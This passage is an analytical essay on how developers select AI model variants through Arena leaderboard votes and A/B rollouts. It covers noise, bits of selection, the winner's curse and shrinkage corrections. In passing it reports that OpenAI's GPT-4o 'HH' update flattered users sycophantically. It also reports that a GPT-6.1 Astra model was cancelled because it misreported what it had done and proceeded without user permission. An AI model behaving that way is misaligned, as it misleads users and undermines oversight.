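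For a developer choosing among its own variants, the bias mostly affects the predicted win rates, with little effect on the order. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it on the 2023–24 votes, no two related models swapped places. The bias does make direct votes between variants more useful. If these votes really are 1.37 times as decisive, each carries almost twice as much information (1.37² = 1.88). In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were.

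### Gaps on Arena in late 2026

The leading models on Arena are about as close together as the variants in these examples. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Scores fell from 1,512 in third place to 1,493 in fifteenth, an average of 1.6 points per place.

The intervals are wider than most of these steps. In Arena's table with intervals, most of the top 20 models have intervals of ±3 to ±6 points, and models with fewer than 5,000 votes have ±9 or ±10. Arena publishes a *rank spread* for each model, which is the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. The model in 24th place, with about 4,000 votes, has a rank spread of 9th to 50th. A variant tested with 1,000 votes would have an interval of about ±22 points, which is more than the gap between third place and fifteenth.

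IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520 ± 5 from 27,193 votes. If the two errors are independent and nothing else is known about the models, the chance that Carbon is better is about 89%. That is fairly clear for a seven-point gap, but it took more than 31,000 votes.

A leader's position can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) examined an earlier set of 57,477 Arena votes and found that removing two well-chosen ones changed the top model. This was mainly because the runner-up was close behind. When the researchers excluded every game involving the runner-up, they had to remove 38 votes to unseat the leader.

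The table also gives a rough idea of σ, the spread among a developer's variants. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each appear twice, with and without a "High" setting, and the entries in each pair are seven points apart. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are within two points of one another. Two random draws from a bell curve differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, so a typical gap of seven points would suggest a σ of about six.

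Some versions of one model have differed much more. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's ranking code, includes sample ratings from data released in July 2025, in which three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124, 1,098 and 1,075 points. A pool with that much spread would have a σ of about 25, and 1,000 votes per candidate would then give a ρ² of 0.84 and preserve 2.4 of the 2.9 bits. But those three versions were successive releases, and candidates from the last stage of training for a single release probably differ less. A σ of five to ten points seems a reasonable guess for them, though developers have published too little about rejected variants to confirm it.

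Reliability is much higher for models that differ widely and have many votes. Bakshi and colleagues put it at 0.99 or above for the gaps between related public models, including pairs of very different sizes such as Llama 3 8B and 70B. A leaderboard can therefore rank the whole field very well and still be poor at choosing among one developer's variants.

### What voters reward

So far, "true quality" has meant the score a variant would get from unlimited votes by Arena's users. More votes bring the measured score closer to that value, but they cannot correct for a preference the voters share.

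In 2024, Chiang and colleagues ran the best-known check of the voters' judgement, using models that are now obsolete. They took a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley then judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Arena's users agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

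Such mistakes shrink the measured differences between models. Users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. On the Elo scale, that is a gap of about 250 points for users and 330 to 370 for the experts. The calculation for 27 variants already includes this loss, because it measures the spread in Arena points. But the experts checked only contests with a clear favourite. Nobody has published a similar comparison for variants a few points apart, where agreement would presumably be lower because the answers would be more similar.

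Users also respond to presentation. Arena can adjust for this with *style control*, which adds the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley–Terry fit, so a model gets less credit for long or heavily formatted text. In one Arena table without style control, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 15 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder. In a later table with style control, Muse Wonder was four points ahead. New votes may explain part of this 19-point swing, but style could easily shift a score by the five or ten points that separate one developer's variants.

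Other biases appeared in 2026, when the site began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit, but Arena can correct only the biases it has identified, and any others count as real quality in ρ². If voters slightly prefer a confident tone, for example, extra votes will make the developer more likely to pick the most confident variant, whether or not its answers are better.

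## How many bits one A/B rollout decides

An A/B rollout usually compares two models, so it applies at most one bit of selection, while a leaderboard test with 27 variants can apply up to about 4.8. The rollout may collect much more data, from millions of users rather than a few thousand voters. Even so, the difference between the models is often small enough for noise to hide it.

### From random assignment to launch

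The two groups of users in a rollout are called its *arms*. The rollout assigns users to arms at random, so on average the arms differ only in the model their users get.

The developer tracks several metrics in both arms. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms such as Netflix use such metrics. A *north star* metric measures what the firm ultimately wants, such as users who stay for years. It responds slowly, so firms often decide by a *proxy* metric that responds sooner, such as how much people use the product. The firm can block a launch if a *guardrail* metric, such as app crashes, gets worse.

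Most tests are short. Meta tests its social chat models for seven days. A test this short can miss effects that build up slowly, but a longer one would keep some users on an old model. Many business platforms cannot do that because of the maintenance cost and the uneven experience for users, according to *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026).

At the end, the developer compares the two arms and usually checks whether the gap between them is *statistically significant* at the 5% level. A gap is significant at this level if one at least as large, in either direction, would appear at most 5% of the time when the two models are equally good. The developer ships the new variant to everyone if it is significantly better, and otherwise keeps the current model.

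### The entropy of a yes-or-no decision

A decision to ship or reject reaches the one-bit limit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If only 20% of new variants succeed, the result is easier to guess, and the entropy of the decision is

−0.2 · log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits

Compared with a developer that ships a random 20% of its candidates, a decision to ship applies log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, of selection, and a rejection applies log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. The average is 0.72 bits per test. A single launch can therefore apply more than one bit, but only if most tests end in rejections, which apply much less.

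*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects success rates from several large firms, mostly for changes to websites and search. It also estimates how many apparent successes are due to luck, assuming each test has 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The table adds the entropy at each success rate and the number of bits the decision to ship carries about whether the change really works.

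| Firm | Success rate | Entropy (bits) | Bits about whether the change works | Apparent successes due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 0.61 | 0.34 | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 0.47 | 0.25 | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 26.4% |

If 100 of 1,000 changes work, tests with 80% power pass 80 of them. Of the 900 that do nothing, 2.5%, or about 22, pass by luck. So 22 of the 102 apparent successes are false, which gives the 22%. If the tests have only 20% power, more than half of the apparent successes are false, and each decision carries about 0.03 bits instead of 0.25.

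These rates are rough, since firms count successes differently and nobody knows the true figures. Failures also include both ideas that have no significant effect and ideas that do harm. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) found that at Microsoft about a third of tested ideas improved their target metric, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse.

New versions of an AI model may succeed more often than changes to a website. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight new versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them raised user engagement compared with the baseline. At a success rate of 7 in 8, the entropy is only 0.54 bits, because success is now the expected result. With only eight tests, though, the true rate could be anywhere from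 about a half to nearly one.

Earlier selection probably explains part of Meta's high rate. The company compared checkpoints in offline tests and deployed only the best, so weak candidates rarely reached users. However, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* calls it a common problem for model updates to pass thorough benchmarks and then fail in live A/B tests.

### What noise takes away

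Suppose the metric is the share of users who return the next day, which is 50%. Suppose new variants are as likely to lower this rate as to raise it, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A typical new variant gains or loses about one returning user per thousand users.

Each user either returns or doesn't, which gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average over n users has a variance of 0.25/n, and the difference between two arms has twice that. With a million users per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/1,000,000), or 0.07 percentage points. The reliability, calculated as for leaderboard votes, is

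ρ² = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.67

To work out how often the measured effect has the same sign as the true one, let T be the true effect divided by its standard deviation, and Z the noise divided by its standard deviation. T and Z are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, so the points (T, Z) from many tests form a round cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely.

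The new variant is better when T is positive, and it looks better when ρT + √(1 − ρ²)·Z is positive. Each condition holds on one side of a straight line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines is arccos ρ. The signs disagree only in the two wedges between the lines. Together the wedges cover an angle of 2·arccos ρ out of a full circle of 2π, so

P(right sign) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

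With ρ² at 0.67, ρ is 0.82 and the measured difference has the right sign 80% of the time. If the developer ships every variant that measures better, the decision carries 1 − H(0.80), or 0.29 bits, of information about which model is better.

| Users per arm | Standard error (percentage points) | ρ² | Right sign | Bits about which model is better | Average gain per test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
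| 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 63% | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 80% | 0.29 | 0.033 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.63 | 0.039 |

The last column is the average true improvement per test, counting rejected variants as zero. It equals ρσ/√(2π), where σ is the standard deviation of true effects. As on a leaderboard, noise reduces the bits more than it reduces the gain. Reducing each arm from a million users to 100,000 halves the gain but cuts the bits by more than 80%.

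The largest developers can put many users in each arm of a test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so an arm of a million would have been 0.2% of them. But even these firms have a limited number of users, as Chou and colleagues point out, and must divide them among many simultaneous tests.

### Thresholds, power and sign errors

Requiring statistical significance makes mistaken launches rarer but discards information. With a million users per arm, a new variant would need a measured lead of 0.14 points to ship. Half of the variants are truly better, but only about 13% would reach that lead. About 98% of the variants shipped would be real improvements. However, the developer would reject three quarters of the better ones, and the decision would carry about 0.12 bits, compared with 0.29 without the significance requirement. A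 low success rate may therefore reflect a strict threshold as well as poor candidates.

Kohavi and colleagues give a simple formula for the number of users a test needs. To detect an effect of size δ with 80% power at the 5% level, each arm needs about

n = 16 · variance / δ²

For an effect of 0.1 percentage points on a 50% return rate, this comes to four million users per arm. With one million, the power is about 29%. With 100,000, it is about 7%, and about one in nine significant results would be a *sign error*, showing the effect in the wrong direction. As power falls towards its minimum of 5%, the share of significant results that are sign errors approaches half.

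Larger effects can be detected with far fewer users. Meta's best versions raised the breadth of engagement by 8.8% and its depth by 19.4%. Detecting an 8.8% rise in a 50% return rate, to 54.4%, would take about 2,000 users per arm. For changes of this size, noise has little effect on the decision, and nearly all of the decision's entropy is information about the metric.

Firms can also reduce noise by combining metrics. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) studied hundreds of past tests at ShareChat, which runs short-video apps. It measured false alarms with "A/A tests", in which both arms get the same version, and looked for sign errors in tests with well-checked results. A suitable set of metrics reduced missed effects by 35% compared with daily active users alone, or gave the same power with 3.5 times fewer users. In the example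 with 100,000 users per arm, this would be like having 350,000 per arm, and would raise the 0.05 bits to about 0.15.

### Weak signals at Netflix

A developer can also gain more from the same tests by changing its *decision rule*, the standard procedure for deciding from test results what to launch. Chou and colleagues examined 123 past Netflix A/B tests of changes meant to increase engagement, such as better recommendation algorithms. They estimated how much Netflix would have gained in its north star metric if it had used a different rule for all these tests.

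Adding up the winners' measured gains would overstate the total, because luck helped to choose the winners. Chou and colleagues avoid this with a *cross-validation estimator*:

1. Divide the users in each test at random into equal groups, for example ten.
2. Apply the decision rule to nine of the groups and note which version wins.
3. Measure that version's result in the tenth group, which played no part in the choice.
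4. Repeat until each group has been the one left out, then average the results.

The estimate tends to be slightly low because each choice uses only nine tenths of the data. Using more groups reduces this bias, and at Netflix the number of groups barely affected the results.

Netflix had been launching the version with the largest significant gain on an established proxy metric. Under the most promising alternative, it would launch the version with the largest gain on a new proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant effect. Chou and colleagues estimated that this rule would have raised the cumulative gain by 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the rule was easy to introduce and Netflix adopted it. If bits grow with the square of the gain, as they roughly do when signals are weak, a 33% larger gain means the same tests yield about 1.8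 times as many bits.

This alternative was far ahead of a rule based on the new proxy alone in the simple totals, but about equal to it under cross-validation.

Chou and colleagues also ran simulations meant to resemble tests at firms like Netflix. With a million users per arm, their standard settings imply a ρ² of one third, so the measured effect would have the right sign 70% of the time and the decision would carry 0.11 bits.

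Those figures refer to the metric the firm measures. In the same simulations, true effects on the proxy and the north star have a correlation of 0.8. A developer that relies on the proxy would get the sign of the north star effect right only 65% of the time, which is 0.07 bits. A badly chosen proxy can do worse. For example, people who click a lot may also be more likely to keep their subscriptions, but filling the site with clickbait would raise clicks without making anyone stay.

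### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose an update to GPT-4o. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers had built many versions of the update from slightly different recipes. OpenAI picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then tested these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH was the clear favourite. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

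HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and exaggerated its praise of users. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss this *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement.

OpenAI described the warning more mildly in its post-mortem, writing that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In either account, the users' response outweighed the testers' concerns.

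The sycophancy arose in training, before the A/B test. OpenAI's early assessment was that it came from several changes, including the extra reward based on users' ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test was poorly suited to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

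OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. HH said, for example, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

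These decisions involved few bits. If the handful was five candidates, choosing among them and the model already in service took at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. Counted separately, deciding whether to release HH once it was the favourite took at most one more bit, and so did deciding to withdraw it. OpenAI had already used some bits to cut the original pool, but those came from intelligence and safety scores, not users' reactions. Few bits were enough to select a highly sycophantic variant because training had already produced it, and the A/B test only had to favour it over a few others.

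The rollback returned users to the March version, GG, which reversed the selection of HH over GG but did not remove sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that selects whole models has to accept or reject a model's good and bad traits together.

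Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would require larger changes in how developers build and train models. OpenAI changed its decision rule, promising to treat behaviour problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good.

### Rollouts in 2026

OpenAI blocked a launch on such grounds in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had become worse in two respects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. It had, however, become less prone to laziness.

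A rare veto can supply several bits of selection, but a check that nearly every model passes adds little in a typical round. If, for illustration, OpenAI cancelled one planned release in twenty, each cancellation would supply log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and each release that went ahead would supply 0.07 bits. The average would be 0.29 bits per decision.

Developers also roll out changes to a model's settings or standing instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026 that made it worse for some users:

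- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and reversed this a month later because users preferred better answers.
- A change meant to delete old reasoning once, after a long pause, deleted it repeatedly because of a bug, and the model became forgetful.
- A new instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of its code.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Users had been complaining since early March, but Anthropic at first found it hard to tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. The three changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic eventually undid or fixed all three, but until then noise had weakened selection against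 the worse versions. The company has since promised more gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, combines rollouts with continual training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights of its Composer model, and deploys the new checkpoint if automated tests show no significant regression. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Most of this process is gradient training, and only the choice between deploying a new checkpoint and keeping the old one counts as selection. If 95% of checkpoints pass, each choice has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

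## Why the winner's measured score overstates the selection

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of one model to a leaderboard under different names. If each copy receives 1,000 votes, its rating has a standard error (SE) of about 11 points. Some copies get luckier votes than others, so the highest rating will be, on average, about 22 points above the model's true score. The developer can announce that rating, although the winning copy is no better than the rest.

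This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the top-scoring candidate's measured score to exceed its true value. Singh and colleagues prove that the best of N measured scores is higher on average than a single one whenever the scores vary at all. If the errors follow a bell curve, the size of the gap depends on i, the expected lead of the best of N in standard deviations:

expected inflation = i · SE

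| Identical variants N | Inflation with 1,000 votes each (points) | Inflation with 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 21 |

The best measured score keeps rising with N, the number of copies, even though the copies are equally good. Picking one of the 27 copies still takes 4.75 bits, but those bits select only among random measurement errors.

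The table assumes the errors are independent, which is roughly true on Arena, where different variants mostly get different prompts and voters. On a fixed benchmark, every variant answers the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. If the errors of each pair of variants have correlation r, the shared part cannot affect which variant wins, and the inflation falls to i · SE · √(1 − r).

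The correlation is easy to overestimate. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five trained variants of one small model on two benchmarks. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all the individual questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which is what a leaderboard would rank. The smaller benchmark supplied 91% of the noise in that average, and the variants agreed less often on its questions. With a correlation of 0.90, inflation would be 32% of what it would be if the results were independent; with 0.46, it would be 73%. The correlation for the average also depends on the resampling method. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions.

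### Shrinking the winner's score

When the variants do differ, part of the winner's measured lead is real. The reliability ρ² is the real share, so luck accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ². If the true scores have a standard deviation of σ, the measured lead averages i·√(σ² + SE²), and multiplying by 1 − ρ² gives

expected inflation = i · SE · √(1 − ρ²)

Real differences between variants reduce the inflation because a better variant needs less luck to win. For 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, the inflation is 22 points if the variants are identical, 20 if the standard deviation of their true scores is 5 points, and 9 if it is 25.

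The correction is *shrinkage*, which moves every measured score towards the pool's average:

estimated true score = pool average + ρ² · (measured score − pool average)

With a σ of five points, ρ² is 0.17, and a winner measured at 24 points above average has an estimated true lead of about four points. The same formula applies to the losers. We don't penalize the winner further for having won, because once we know a variant's measured score and the spread of the pool, the others' lower scores add no information about it.

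Shrinkage leaves the order of the variants unchanged if they all have the same number of votes, but it can change which one is chosen if the numbers differ. For example, a variant measured at 20 points above average with 1,000 votes has an estimated true lead of 3.4 points, while one measured at 10 points above average with 10,000 votes has an estimated true lead of 6.7 points.

The weak point is σ, which the developer has to estimate. The variance of the measured scores should be σ² + SE², so the developer can estimate σ² by subtracting SE² from the observed variance. In the example, this gives 146 − 121 = 25, or a σ of five points. But the variance among 27 scores typically differs from its expected value by about 28%, or 40 in this case, so the developer could easily get any σ from zero to eight points. Data from earlier pools of variants would narrow the range.

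### The information that goes into a lucky choice

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general limit on inflation, for any way of choosing which result to report:

bias ≤ σ√(2I)

In the formula, σ is the noise in a single estimate, which on a leaderboard is the standard error. I is the *mutual information*, in nats, between the choice and the noisy estimates, with the true values held fixed. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise.

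If the developer chooses without looking at the votes, I is zero and there is no bias. For example, a developer might pick the best of 27 variants by coding test results and submit only that one to Arena. Its Arena score would be free of the winner's curse, even though the developer applied as many bits of selection as if it had used votes.

When N variants are identical, noise alone determines which one wins, so I is ln N. The limit on inflation is then SE·√(2 ln N). For 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, that limit is 28 points, and the actual inflation is 22.

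Real differences between variants fall between these cases. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, one of which had a higher true value than the rest. As its advantage grew from one to four standard errors, it was chosen more reliably, and both the information I and the bias fell. A developer can also reduce I by choosing at random among the top few variants. Picking one of the top three out of 27 lowers I from ln 27 to ln 9 and the limit on the bias from 28 points to 23, but the chosen variant will be slightly worse on average.

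The bound also implies that an inflation of B points requires at least (B/SE)²/2 nats of information about the noise. In the example with a σ of five points, the 20-point inflation is about 1.8 standard errors, so it requires at least 2.4 bits. The same round applies at least about 0.5 bits to true quality. Together these make up the 2.9 bits that perfect measurement would have applied to quality. Because the votes are noisy, most of the selection acts on luck instead, and the ratio of quality to luck is ρ² to 1 − ρ². Both figures are minimums, so their sum is less than the 4.75 bits that the choice takes.

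### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues argued that a developer can raise its Arena score by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best. They supported this with a simulation and two live tests. Arena disputed their reading of both.

The simulation uses a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. According to the revised paper's main text, testing 20 of them raises the best score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of findings still gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and Arena's reply addresses a claim of 100 points or more. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of 27 points among measured scores. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would imply a standard deviation of 65.

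Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation drew scores directly from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen. The revised paper describes simulated battles and fitted ratings, but the simulation still requires an assumption about how much the variants' true strengths differ.

For the live tests, Singh and colleagues submitted two pairs of Cohere's Aya Vision models to Arena, the first in March 2025. One pair was two identical copies, and the other was two different candidates that both looked good in Cohere's own tests.

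| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Other models in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,052 (±21/22) | 1,069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,059 (±18/23) | 1,097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies do not really differ because their intervals overlap. (It gave the lower score as 1,054.) The intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points, so two identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Arena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but choosing the higher of two noisy scores causes the winner's curse, which would add six points on average to the chosen score.

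The 38-point gap is harder to explain by noise, which alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The true gap is still probably smaller. If the true scores of variants like these have a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate shrinks from 38 points to 5. With a standard deviation of 10 points it shrinks to 15, and with 25 points it shrinks to 31.

Arena also ran a simulation set up with real Arena data. It submitted identical variants many times, and after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, the best score was inflated by about 11 points. Without ties, the formula i · SE gives 2.25 × 6.3, or 14 points. If a quarter of the votes are ties, the standard error is 13% smaller and the prediction falls to 12 points.

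*Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the bias follows C·√(log M / n), where M is the number of variants, n the number of votes and C a constant. Russo and Zou's bound for identical variants has the same form. With the natural logarithm and no ties, the bound gives a C of about 490 points, so the bias is at most 18 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The note calls the bias tiny because n is at least 3,000 on Arena. At 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's 2026 policy, i · SE gives a bias of 25 points for 50 identical variants, or 21 with ties.

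Arena's other argument is that new votes remove the bias. A released model keeps collecting votes that played no part in the choice, and these are unbiased. If the developer chose the model using n votes and it has since received m fresh ones, the inflation falls to n/(n + m) of its original size. In 2025 Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. After 1,000 test votes and 2,000 fresh ones, an inflation of 22 points would fall to about seven. Reducing it to less than one point would take more than 21,000 fresh votes.

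Fresh votes correct the published score, but they come too late to change which variant the developer chose. If the developer picked a mediocre variant because of lucky votes, it has already been released.

Much of the dispute is about whether the variants truly differ. In Arena's simulation they are identical, so all of the gain is luck. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues they differ. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that this second simulation mixes real differences with noise, and that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's job. The formulas above separate the gain due to real differences from the gain due to luck, and the table applies them to 20 variants with 3,000 votes each.

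| Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck | Bits about true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 2.4 |

If Singh and colleagues are right that the gain is about 50 points, σ must be about 25. Nearly all of the gain would then be real, in the sense that Arena's users would prefer the winner in new votes too, and private testing would be a fairly strong form of selection. If Arena's model of identical variants is more accurate, the gain is small, none of it is real, and private testing applies almost no selection. A σ of five to ten points seems likely for variants of a single release, which would put the selection between these extremes, at one to two bits.

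Singh and colleagues also raise a fairness complaint that does not depend on luck. In another of their simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submits only one. Arena answers that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for.

### How often the leader is really the best

The winner's curse also affects the ranking of models from different developers. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) examined this with data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy on fixed sets of questions. Across redraws of the questions, the model in first place was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The sets of models that could plausibly be the best, at a 95% confidence level, contained between 8 and 35 models. A simulation of Arena's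 votes showed the same instability.

Yang and Chen found that neighbours on the first version of that leaderboard were just as hard to separate. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, from a different developer, only three passed an ordinary significance test. One of the three was the claim for first place. If the top model's developer had privately tested 27 variants, that claim would hold up only if the scores of any two variants had a correlation of at least 0.85.

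Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the inflation itself on 14 benchmarks. They estimate it by resampling:

1. Draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, smaller than the full set, with repeats allowed.
2. Rank all the models again on this sample.
3. Compare the new leader's score on the sample with its score on the full set.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences, and scale the result down to the noise level of the full set.

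The smaller sample matters because an ordinary resample of full size can give wrong answers when the leading models are nearly tied.

The leaders' scores were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. In that test, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

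An inflation of 0.9 points is about half the standard error of a single score on SWE-bench Verified. It is this small because most of the 173 models on the list are well behind the leaders, and all of them attempt the same tasks. If the models were equally good and their errors were independent, the inflation would be several times larger.

A leaderboard's top model can reflect a good deal of selection even though it may not be the best. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues place 13 of the 173 models in an unresolved leading group. Picking one model from 173 takes 7.4 bits. Narrowing the field to those 13 accounts for 3.7 bits, and the other 3.7 come from picking one of the 13, a choice the data can barely support.

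### Winners of A/B tests

In an A/B rollout, the winner's curse arises when the developer ships only variants with a significant measured lead. In the earlier example, the true effects of new variants on the return rate have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With a million users per arm, the shipped variants have an average measured gain of 0.20 points and an average true gain of 0.13. With 100,000 users per arm, the average measured gain is 0.54 points, six times the average true gain of 0.09.

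Firms often add up the gains from all their launches, which adds up the inflation too. An early correction came from Airbnb, where Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, adjusted the total. If the firm launches every change whose measured effect exceeds a threshold K, a change with true effect μ contributes an expected bias of

SE · φ((K − μ)/SE)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The true effect is unknown, so the measured one takes its place. The firm sums this quantity over all its tests and subtracts the result from the total measured gain. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, point out that this corrects the total for a group of tests and not the estimate for any single one.

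Deng and colleagues measured the bias in 1,026 past experiments by one product team. They randomly split each experiment's users into two halves, A and B, and treated B as a repeat of the test. They then selected the 168 experiments in which half A showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1. If none of the changes had done anything, about 103 experiments would have met that threshold by chance. Because the selection used only half A, half B gave unbiased estimates of the same changes' effects, and these were systematically smaller than half A's estimates.

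The gap was wider in experiments with fewer than 20 million users and narrower for large effects, which needed hardly any correction. Shrinkage with a fixed ρ² cannot reproduce this pattern, because it reduces every effect by the same proportion. Deng and colleagues conclude that true effects have heavier tails than a bell curve. Most changes do very little and a few do a lot, so a large measured effect is more likely to be real than the simple formula implies.

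Meta's researchers built this into a correction. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, replace the fixed variance of true effects, τ, with a value that depends on the measured effect Δ:

v = (Δ² + τ)/4

and then multiply Δ by v/(v + SE²). In the example with a million users per arm, a measured gain of 0.2 points shrinks to 0.14, about the same as under the simple formula. A measured gain of 0.5 points shrinks only to 0.46, compared with 0.33 under the simple formula.

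In a test on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated with new users, simple shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12% less error than the raw measurements did, and the hybrid method predicted them with 21% less. The repeat results are noisy too, so the percentage reduction in error is probably larger when measured against the true effects.

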